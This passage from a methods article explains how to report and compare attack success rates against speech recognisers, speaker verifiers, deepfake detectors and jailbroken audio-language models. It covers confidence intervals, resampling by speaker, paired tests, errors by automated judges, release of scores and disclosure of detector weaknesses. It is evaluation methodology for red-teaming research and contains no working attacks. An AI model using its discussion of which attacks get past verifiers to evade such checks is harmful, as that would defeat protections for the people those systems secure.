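Two studies can use the same definitions, recordings, models and rooms and still report different rates, because each tests only a sample of the possible attempts. A confidence interval shows how much of the difference could be due to chance. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

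### How little ten trials show

For $n$ independent trials with an observed success rate $\hat p$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down in small tests. For 9 successes in 10 it runs up to 109%, and for 10 in 10 it has no width at all.

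| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The 100% that Fang and colleagues reported for ten commands is compatible with a true rate of 72% over all commands of that kind. Tests on 100 recordings are common in this literature and are large enough to detect big differences. When Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 recordings, it succeeded 66% of the time on one LSTM recogniser and 91% on another. The intervals are 56% to 75% and 84% to 95%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data: an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 85% and 90% requires nearly 700 separate recordings for each attack.

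The interval is also valid only if the researcher chose what to report before seeing the results. If 500 versions of a clip each work 80% of the time, an average of about 54 would work in all ten test plays by luck. A researcher who picked one of those and reported 10 out of 10 would get an interval of 72% to 100%, but its true rate would still be 80%.

### Trials that share a command or a speaker

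The Wilson formula assumes that trials are independent. Trials that share a command, a speaker or a carrier clip (the music or speech that hides the attack) tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials. In the earlier example of ten commands with 20 clips each, 60 of the 200 clips worked, which gives a Wilson interval of 24% to 37%. But the number of working clips per command ranged from 0 to 20, so another ten commands could have given a very different rate.

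Resampling whole commands accounts for this. The researcher draws ten commands at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, keeps all 20 clips for each, and recalculates the success rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the success rates form the interval. Here it runs from about 14% to 50%, nearly three times as wide as the Wilson interval. Adding commands would narrow it, but making 100 clips per command instead of 20 would barely help.

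A common shortcut is to calculate an effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models, where many prompts come from the same template:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.37, so the 200 clips give about as much information as 25 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. With 25 trials per group and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 70% smaller than the number of trials.

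If all ten commands succeed, every resample also gives 100%, so resampling produces an interval with no width. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023), a study of face matching, found that the resampling methods it tested gave intervals that were too narrow when the false rejection rate was close to its limit. A Wilson interval adjusted for dependence performed better.

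### Intervals for equal error rates

Deepfake detectors can do much better on some voices than on others, even when the same system made all the fakes. In *AUDETER* (2025), a dataset of synthetic speech, the average score of the detector RawNet2 ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 across voices from one synthesiser. A test with thousands of recordings of a few speakers can therefore be much less informative than it looks.

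Elabid and Arar measured how much equal error rates vary with the speakers sampled. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew speakers with replacement, separately for bona fide and fake speech, kept all the recordings of each speaker drawn, and recalculated the threshold and equal error rate. On In-the-Wild, one of their detectors had an equal error rate of 21.0%, with an interval from 15.6% to 27.0%.

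If the recordings were independent, and the two error rates changed equally fast around the threshold, the standard error of an equal error rate $e$ would be roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{bona fide}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{fake}}}\right)}$$

For In-the-Wild, with 19,963 bona fide recordings and 11,816 fakes, treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of about ±0.5 percentage points. Resampling whole speakers widens it to ±5.7, which means the 31,779 recordings provide roughly as much precision as 200 independent ones. Elabid and Arar found that trimming silence lowered the equal error rate on In-the-Wild by 2.0 to 4.4 percentage points in six configurations. All six improvements were significant when they resampled recordings, but only three were when they resampled speakers.

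Speaker verification researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Significance Test in Speaker Recognition Data Analysis with Data Dependency*, worked with 12,672 scores for genuine users, which came from only 132 enrolled speakers with 96 scores each. They resampled these groups of scores, then the scores within each group. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, later confirmed that reusing the same people raises the standard error of the detection cost. Intervals from this resampling may still be too narrow, because each impostor trial also involves a second person, the impostor, and the scores are grouped only by enrolled speaker.

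Confidence intervals for word error rates also need resampling, because these rates aren't simple proportions of successes. In simulations with strongly dependent utterances, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) found that resampling single utterances gave intervals less than half as wide as those from resampling whole blocks of related utterances. Only the block intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time.

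### Two attacks on the same inputs

When researchers run two attacks on the same recordings, the recordings on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which attack is better. Only the others do. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 recordings and attack B on 82. These totals could arise in different ways:

| | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
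| Case 1 | 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Case 2 | 72 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |

If the attacks were equally good, each recording on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With $b$ recordings where only A succeeds and $c$ where only B does, the exact McNemar test gives

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}$$

Fair coin tosses would rarely split 9–1, but an 18–10 split would not be unusual. A reader given only the 90% and 82% figures can't tell which split occurred, and an unpaired test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.10 for both splits.

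If the recordings share speakers, the researcher can resample speakers, use the same resamples for both attacks, and calculate an interval for the difference. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends this approach for comparing any two systems on speech data.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference. Wu and colleagues compared two verifiers with detection costs of 0.0222 and 0.0290. Their intervals overlapped slightly, but a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0058. The p-value was this low partly because both systems scored the same trials, so their costs tended to rise and fall together. The overlap would have been misleading even without that correlation, because the published standard errors would then give a p-value of about 0.016, still below the usual cut-off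 of 0.05.

However, this was one of ten pairwise comparisons among five systems. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below 0.005, and 0.0058 is slightly above that. The problem is larger in papers that compare a new attack with many others on many models.

### Variation between training runs

Resampling the test set shows how a particular trained detector might do on other recordings, but not what would happen if someone trained it again. Ferrer and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a system, which will be used exactly as it is, and evaluating a method, which others will use to train their own systems. Most research papers make claims about methods, so they need more than one training run.

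Results can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines choices such as the order of the training data. In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained the deepfake detector AASIST3 with several additions to the usual training objective, using three seeds for each. With the first seed, one addition lowered the average equal error rate over five test sets from 34.9% to 30.7%, an improvement large enough for many papers to publish. With the second seed, the same addition gave 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs. The addition was so weak that it hardly changed the training objective, so both results mostly reflect the choice of seed.

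Three runs may also be too few to reveal the problem. Without any addition, the three seeds gave almost identical averages, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Lysikova and colleagues attribute this similarity to chance. Their detectors trained for only four epochs with untuned settings and performed badly, so better-trained ones may vary less. In *Kiwano* (2026), a toolkit for speaker verification, four training runs averaged an equal error rate of 5.71% on unfamiliar data, with a standard deviation of only 0.17 points.

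The run with the lowest error on the development data may not have the lowest error on the test data. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) trained one detector with six seeds. The equal error rate ranged from 2.68% to 5.49% on the development data and from 5.83% to 6.51% on the test data. The seed that did worst on the development data did best on the test data.

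A "±" after an error rate often covers only the variation between training runs. For the detector with an equal error rate of 21.0% on In-the-Wild, Elabid and Arar report a standard deviation of 0.38 points over five seeds. That figure excludes the much larger uncertainty from the choice of speakers. Ferrer and colleagues suggest resampling the test data for each seed and pooling the results into one interval. With three seeds, that interval will still be rough.

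### When no attack succeeds

If an attack fails in all $n$ trials, its true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no successes satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. Ten failures leave rates up to 26% open (the approximation gives 30%), 100 failures leave 3%, and 1,000 leave 0.3%. A paper that reports "0%" for a defence tested on 50 recordings has ruled out only rates above about 6%.

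Kaur asks how far such a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the true success rate is either $p_1$, which would be unacceptable, or a lower rate $p_0$. The clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

If a system passes all 520 trials, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14 (a likelihood ratio of 0.073). For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds barely change. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 trials 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that tests of this size provide a lot of information about common failures and very little about rare ones.

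Kaur also calculates that, when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single success would. Both results favour the lower rate, because a tester would expect 5.2 successes at 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%. It doesn't follow from this calculation that a clean result can outweigh proof that an attack works.

How strongly a clean result suggests robustness also depends on the attack. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of robust ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by nine. If it would succeed against 90% of vulnerable systems and 85% of robust ones, even five failed campaigns divide those odds by less than eight. When each query builds on the previous answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many queries it takes.

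These calculations assume that trials are approximately independent, as Kaur stresses. Suppose a verifier rejects 1,000 attacked recordings, 100 from each of ten speakers. If the recordings are independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.3%. If all of a speaker's recordings succeed or fail together, the test amounts to only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. The true limit lies between these values and depends on how strongly successes cluster, which a test with no successes can't measure.

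### Errors that more trials don't reduce

More independent trials narrow the interval around the quantity a study measures, even if the reader needs a different quantity. They don't make a success rate counted per clip comparable with one counted per command.

A larger sample does not remove a judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly counted 16% of failed attacks as successes turned a true attack success rate of 2% into a measured rate of about 17%. The interval is roughly 11% to 26% with 100 responses and 16% to 18% with 10,000. Neither interval contains the true rate, but the narrower one makes the larger study look more convincing.

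Researchers can correct for the judge's errors, but only as precisely as they know the error rates. If they estimated the judge's 16% false positive rate from 100 failed responses that people had labelled, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 24%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 10%, even after 10,000 attacks. To narrow that range, researchers would need more human-labelled responses.

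## What a comparable paper would report

Researchers have already recommended most of what would make these papers comparable, but each group has written about one kind of target. Chouldechova et al. and Wan et al. cover jailbreaks of text models, while Zhou and Wang, and Schäfer and Steinebach, cover deepfake detectors. Most of their advice applies to other targets, although it conflicts in a few places.

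### What researchers already recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to define what an attack success rate should measure before they run the attack, including the attacker's goals, the conditions and what counts as success. Researchers should then check that the quantities behind two rates are worth comparing, and that answering each "harmful" request would really be a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. Researchers should also report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack, and correct the rates if those errors differ much.

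Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count a response as a success whenever it follows the request or only when it could cause harm. Researchers should choose a judge that fits this criterion and, where possible, check it against a small set of human labels and report what the annotators know about the subject. The paper should give the judge's prompt, version and cut-off. For comparisons, Wan and colleagues suggest trying more than one judge.

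Zhou and Wang recommend that papers on deepfake detectors report, in addition to the equal error rate, either the half total error rate or the two error rates it averages, at a threshold carried over from the training domain. They also want researchers who adjust scores without labels to test the adjustment on at least two different proportions of real and fake audio. Schäfer and Steinebach recommend that anyone who introduces a detector report results at several thresholds and use measures besides the equal error rate.

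All of this advice asks researchers to disclose choices that a reader can't recover from a percentage.

### Where the advice conflicts

The first conflict is over judges. Running two judges can show that a conclusion is unstable, but only human labels could settle which judge is right. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked more vulnerable instead of Sonnet.

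Labelling enough responses for every system and attack takes a lot of work. A study of five attacks on ten systems has 50 combinations, so it would need 2,500 labelled failed attacks to have 50 for each. Even then, if the judge wrongly counted one of the 50 failed attacks in a combination as a success, its false positive rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10.5%.

Researchers can reduce human labelling by running several judges on every response and having people label only those on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. In the data from Wan and colleagues, eight judges disagreed on only 11% of the responses, but these contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator found. The random sample is still necessary because the other nine successes were among the responses on which all the judges agreed. Each response in that sample needs more weight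 in the overall rate because it represents many unlabelled ones.

The second conflict is over thresholds. Zhu and colleagues use a probability of 0.5 by default, while Zhou and Wang take the threshold from the equal-error point on ASVspoof 2019. Both thresholds are fixed, but they can be far apart. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, Zhou and Wang's threshold of 4.97 corresponds to a 99.3% probability of bona fide speech, which is much stricter than 0.5. A paper therefore needs to give the threshold's value and explain where it came from. Testing several thresholds, as Schäfer and Steinebach suggest, shows how much the choice affects the results. Researchers should still name one as the main threshold before they see the test results, so that they can't pick whichever makes their detector look best.

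Zhu and colleagues also prefer accuracy to the equal error rate, partly because some of their datasets contain only one class and so have no equal error rate. On such a dataset, accuracy is 100% minus either the false acceptance rate or the false rejection rate, and naming that rate would be clearer. Their detector was 8.7% accurate on a set of replayed genuine speech, which means it called 91.3% of those recordings fake.

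### A minimum report

The table combines these recommendations with the problems described in earlier sections. The last column gives the reason for each entry.

| Entry | Speech recogniser | Speaker verification | Deepfake detector | Audio-language model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rule | Exact target phrase, or rise in word error rate over clean speech | Stranger accepted, or enrolled user rejected | Fake accepted as bona fide | Written criterion; judge's prompt and version | "Success" has several meanings |
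| Denominator | All phrases or clips tried, including failures | Attempts that failed without the attack | Fakes rejected without the attack, by synthesiser | All harmful requests tested | Ordinary errors and filtering change the rate |
| Attempts | Clips per phrase, plays per clip | Tries per pair of stranger and user | Versions of each fake | Responses per request | Extra tries raise the rate |
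| Threshold and its source | None for transcripts | Value, and data used to set it | Value, and data used to set it | Judge's cut-off, if it gives scores | Test labels are unavailable in use |
| Clean performance | Word error rate | Both error rates at the same threshold | Both error rates at the same threshold | Success without an attack; refusals of harmless requests | Shows what the attack added |
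| Distortion | Signal-to-noise ratio; listening test if the attack is "hidden" | The same, and whether the voice still sounds like the original speaker | Change from the unattacked fake | The same as for a recogniser, if the attack alters sound | Louder attacks are easier |
| Data subset | Corpus portion, file list, target phrases | Speakers and list of pairs | Edition, track, file list, trimming, codec | Requests, languages, voices | Names of datasets are ambiguous |
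| Model version | Checkpoint and decoding settings | Checkpoint and enrolment recordings | Checkpoint and training data | Checkpoint, system prompt, temperature | Models change under the same name |
| Access | Knowledge of model and defence, queries, file or loudspeaker | The same, and whether the attacker sees scores | The same, and whether the attacker sees scores | The same, and whether the attacker sees replies | Access affects difficulty |
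| Interval | Resample phrases and speakers | Resample speakers | Resample speakers and synthesisers | Resample requests | Related trials are not independent |

For a commercial service with no published version, the test date can stand in for the checkpoint. "Not measured" is a good entry when there is no measurement to report. A reader who sees that entry for distortion will know not to compare the success rate with that of a hidden attack.

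Only researchers who want to put a percentage on an attack and compare it with someone else's need the whole table. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that only aims to find examples of undesirable behaviour. One recording that unlocks a bank account is an important finding even without a success rate.

### Rewriting "95% success"

Suppose an abstract claims, "Our attack reaches 95% success against speaker verification." Another team can't tell from this what it would have to beat. The following version, with invented numbers, would let it run the same test:

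> We altered strangers' recordings to make a speaker verifier accept them as an enrolled user. We paired each of 40 users from VoxCeleb with ten strangers, never using a stranger twice, which gave 400 pairs. We had five recordings of each stranger. The verifier was a public ECAPA model, and we set its threshold to accept 1% of strangers' recordings on separate development speakers. On the test speakers, it accepted 1.5% of strangers' unaltered recordings and rejected 3.8% of the users' own. We left out 24 pairs in which the verifier accepted at least one of the stranger's unaltered recordings. Of the other 376 pairs, it accepted the first altered recording in 233 (62%, interval 54% to 70%) and at least one of the five in 357 (95%, interval 90% to 98%). We calculated the intervals by resampling users. We had full knowledge of the model, which had no added defence, and gave it audio files directly.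 Every altered recording had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB. We ran no listening test. The supplement contains the list of pairs, the model's checksum and the score of every recording.

This is too long for an abstract, but the abstract could say, "We tested our attack on strangers whom a public verifier had rejected five times out of five. The attack got 62% of them accepted on the first try and 95% within five tries."

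A team whose attack works 70% of the time on the first try now knows to compare that rate with the 62%. The original abstract would have made the new attack look much worse. If the team uses the same pairs, it can also count those on which only one of the two attacks succeeded and run a paired test.

The 62% success rate for one try and the 95% rate within five aren't enough to calculate the rate at a bank that allows three. If every pair had the same independent 62% chance on each try, 99.2% would succeed within five ($1 - 0.38^5$), rather than 95%. Some pairs must therefore be harder than others, or a stranger's five recordings must tend to succeed or fail together. To calculate the three-try rate, the bank would need the outcome of every try.

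### Why releasing every trial is better than choosing a better headline

If the verifier accepted $c$ of a stranger's $n$ altered recordings, the chance that at least one of $K$ randomly chosen recordings works is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

For a pair with two successes in five tries, the chance of getting in within three tries is $1 - 1/10$, or 90%. Averaging this chance over all pairs gives the three-try rate. The calculation takes a few lines of code, and a bank that allows two or four tries can run it on the same file of outcomes.

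No headline measure can serve every reader like this. A researcher who compares model designs may want the equal error rate, while a bank wants the error rates at its own threshold, perhaps with its own costs. The file gives both of them what they need, provided that the researchers recorded enough:

| What another team wants to calculate | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| Equal error rate, area under the curve, or error rates at another threshold | Raw score and true label of every recording, with and without the attack |
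| Detection cost with other costs, or accuracy and F1 with another class mix | The same |
| Success within fewer tries | The outcome of each try and the goal it belongs to |
| Worst result for any synthesiser | A code for the synthesiser |
| An interval that allows for shared speakers | A code for the speaker |
| A paired comparison of two attacks | Identifiers that match across both studies |
| Success under another judge | The full responses and requests, not just the verdicts |

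Schäfer and Steinebach leave accuracy out of their tables for lack of space, and the few accuracies in their text are inconsistent with their equal error rates. If they had published the scores, a reader could work out the right values in minutes and see which definition of F1 they used.

Researchers should release a detector's raw scores at full precision. If they convert the scores to probabilities and round to two decimals, raw scores of 8 and 12 both become 1.00. This loses the order of the two recordings, which is part of the information needed to calculate the equal error rate.

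Some questions require new experiments no matter how good the file is. Five tries per goal can't give a reliable success rate for 50 tries. Scores from a digital test don't show how the attack would do through a loudspeaker, and results at 20 dB don't show how it would do at 30 dB. Nor does the file show how it would do on another model or against a new defence. Other researchers can find a judge's mistakes only if they have the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logged data wasn't enough for their reanalysis.

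### Misuse and privacy

A list of scores is much less dangerous to publish than the attack's code or the altered recordings, and most of the calculations above need only scores and labels. Responses from audio-language models are riskier, because responses to successful attacks may contain usable harmful instructions. Wan and colleagues plan to release their responses, judgments and human labels for research use with a content warning, which won't stop anyone who wants the instructions. For the most dangerous requests, publishing the labels and sharing the responses only with researchers who ask would be safer, though it would make it harder for others to check the judge.

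Scores can also help an attacker if they show which kind of attack gets through. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), a standard for testing how well biometric systems detect attacks, compares two systems that face ten kinds of attack. The first always detects nine kinds and never detects the tenth, while the second detects 85% of attacks of each kind. The first has the better average, 90%, but an attacker who learns about the tenth kind can get past it every time.

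A paper that names the kind of fake a system misses most often would tell attackers which kind to use. If the system is in service, researchers can tell the vendor first and publish the results with code names for the kinds of fake. Readers could still calculate the error rate for each kind and see the worst case. Code names would achieve little for a public model tested on public fakes, since anyone can run the same test.

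To protect privacy, SocialDF contains links instead of recordings, so people can still remove their videos. But this means the test set shrinks over time. Of 1,066 links to deepfakes, Schäfer and Steinebach could use only 967, because some videos had disappeared and they left out others that required a login. A team that downloads the set next year will probably get fewer. If both teams publish a score for each video with its link identifier, anyone can compare their detectors on the videos that both teams had.

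Speaker codes can usually replace names without affecting the calculations. Researchers don't need to release voiceprints for any entry in the table above. They should therefore normally publish scores and identifiers for public datasets, with restrictions on harmful responses, private voices and flaws in systems that people still use.

### Shared tools

Several research groups have published software that runs many of these tests in the same way for everyone:

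| Tool | Target | What it makes consistent | What users must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUDDT | Deepfake detectors | Downloading and labelling 31 datasets, audio length, measures | Threshold, labels for rebuilt speech |
| WeDefense | Deepfake detectors, including for partly fake speech | Data handling, model code, calibration, measures | Training and test data, settings |
| robust_speech | Speech recognisers | Attack code and models | Noise levels, recordings, targets |
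| SpeakerGuard | Speaker recognition | Models, datasets, attacks, defences, measures | What the attacker knows |

The AUDDT toolkit takes a trained detector and a settings file, converts the datasets to one format, runs the detector, saves its scores for each dataset and calculates the measures. Zhu and colleagues label every dataset by ten attributes, such as language and generation method, so users can see where a detector fails. The detector they tested was more than 90% accurate on ASVspoof 2019 and 2021, but a paper that used only ASVspoof would have missed its failures on other datasets. It reached 96% on one set of fakes from newer generators, but only 42% on another and 26% on a Japanese dataset.

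AUDDT evaluates finished detectors, whereas WeDefense also supports training them. Zhang and colleagues argue that fair comparison requires shared code as well as shared data and measures, because each detector's released code usually handles the data differently. For instance, code that cuts recordings to a fixed length can remove the fake words, leaving genuine speech labelled "fake". WeDefense can avoid this by using recordings of varying length. It calculates the equal error rate, both detection costs and the log-likelihood-ratio cost.

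Olivier and Raj released robust_speech with their comparison of seven recognisers. They gave each attack at least as many optimisation steps as its inventors had used. For targeted attacks, they used whichever of three sentences was closest in length to the true transcript. A paper that used longer targets would probably report a weaker attack.

Chen and colleagues built SpeakerGuard, a platform for comparing defences for speaker recognition. It includes attacks that adapt to a defence, and its results include more than success rates. Adding a new transformation of the acoustic features to adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked recordings, raised accuracy by 13.62% and made the attack take about 100 times as much effort.

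None of these four tools covers audio-language models, although JALMBench does some of the same work for them. A paper that uses one of these tools should give the release number, since a later release may have different datasets or defaults. Users can also change the labels in AUDDT, so two teams using the same release could get very different accuracies on rebuilt speech.

Shared set-ups also don't fix measurement errors. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a benchmark whose developers gave every model the same length limit because they found that attack success fell as models wrote longer responses. The judge probably made more mistakes on long responses, since adding text to a harmful answer doesn't usually make it harmless. A common length limit doesn't show how many mistakes the judge makes at that length.

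### How far the formal standards fit

The ISO/IEC standard with the ten-attack example is the closest thing to an official rulebook for presentation attacks, the part of this field in which someone presents a fake or altered biometric to the sensor. It calls for testers to analyse each "species" of attack separately. A species is roughly a group of attack tools made in the same way, such as fake fingerprints made from one material. For audio, the nearest equivalent is probably one synthesiser or one attack algorithm with fixed settings.

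Using the standard's names for errors would also prevent some confusion. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks the system takes for genuine, and a matching rate gives the share of bona fide presentations it takes for attacks. Readers can tell from these names which class the system got wrong, which they can't from "false positive". The terms listed on the Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz also include a separate error rate for attacks of a given "attack potential", which reflects the effort and expertise an attack requires.

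The 2023 edition added a measure for whole systems. The biometrics company ID R&D describes it as essentially the rate at which the system accepts attacks plus the rate at which it rejects genuine users. A system that rejected everyone would score 100%, so a vendor couldn't get a good result just by setting a very strict threshold. If every impostor attempt is an attack, this sum is twice the half total error rate and has the same weakness.

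Following the standard doesn't guarantee comparable numbers. ISO/IEC warn that error rates for attack detection are not necessarily comparable across similar tests, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. One reason is that testers differ in skill. Another is that nobody can list every attack, so results for one set of attacks may not apply to another. Similarly, a deepfake detector's results may not apply to audio from a new synthesiser.

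The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, such as playing an altered recording to a speaker verifier's microphone. It does not cover sending the verifier an audio file, so it excludes the many papers that test only digital input.

Standards for injection attacks come closer to those tests. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) places these attacks between data capture and signal processing. According to Biometric Update's *vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the European specification, CEN/TS 18099, applies to other biometrics as well as face recognition, which people mostly associate with these attacks. The specification leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC series but includes tests with legitimate users, according to BSI's *biometric data injection attack detection*. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric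 data injection attack detection*, is listed as a working draft and includes guidance on test plans.

These documents all cover biometric systems. They could help with speaker verification and the detectors that protect it, but they don't define when a wrong transcript or a jailbroken answer counts as a successful attack. Researchers who attack speech recognisers or audio-language models can borrow the practice of reporting each kind of attack separately, but they will need other sources for the rest of their rules.

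### One fixed benchmark or several measures

The simplest way to make papers comparable would be for everyone to use the same recordings and measure. Wang and colleagues did much of this in ASVspoof 5. In the closed condition, every team had to use the same restricted data, so a better result couldn't come from a larger training collection. One main measure determined the ranking.

A fixed measure also makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering result. Suppose a new detector is no better than an old one, and its developers compare them with four measures on five datasets. If each of the 20 comparisons had an independent 5% chance of favouring the new detector by luck, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Real comparisons aren't fully independent, so the chance is lower, but the developers could still report only a lucky result in the abstract.

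A fixed benchmark encourages researchers to tune their detectors to it. Suppose a team builds 20 equally good versions of a detector, and their measured equal error rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the variation is independent, the best version will look about 0.9 points better than average. The team may publish that version in good faith, and others will then build on it. Over several years, researchers can end up fitting their detectors to the peculiarities of one test set, such as the silences at the start of genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019. Zhu and colleagues note that researchers have begun to report saturated performance on the usual datasets, while the same detectors do badly on real-world fakes. Berisha and colleagues argue that useful detectors must withstand changing conditions instead of being optimised for fixed benchmarks.

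Reporting several measures helps only if they capture different things. Singh and colleagues use four: the equal error rate, the area under the curve, F1 and the false rejection rate at 1% false acceptance. The equal error rate and the area under the curve depend only on how the detector ranks the recordings. So does the false rejection rate if its threshold comes from the test data, and in that case none of these would reveal a badly placed threshold. F1 could, but only if the researchers set the threshold in advance. A shorter list would be more informative: the equal error rate, both error rates at a preset threshold, and the worst result for any synthesiser.

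Researchers would do better to choose one test set, one threshold and one main measure before testing, and to report those results even if they are disappointing. They would then add results on newer datasets and other measures, and release the scores. ASVspoof 5 already works partly like this, since its organisers ranked detectors by one cost measure but also published calibration results.

The core has to change occasionally, or developers will tune their detectors to it. Zhu and colleagues hope to turn AUDDT into a "living benchmark" to which other researchers contribute datasets. But if its contents change continuously, a result from March may not be comparable with one from September. Numbered releases would solve this, as long as someone runs a few old detectors on each new release. If those detectors score worse, the test has become harder, and readers can allow for that when comparing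 papers from different years. Developers would need to keep their old checkpoints available.
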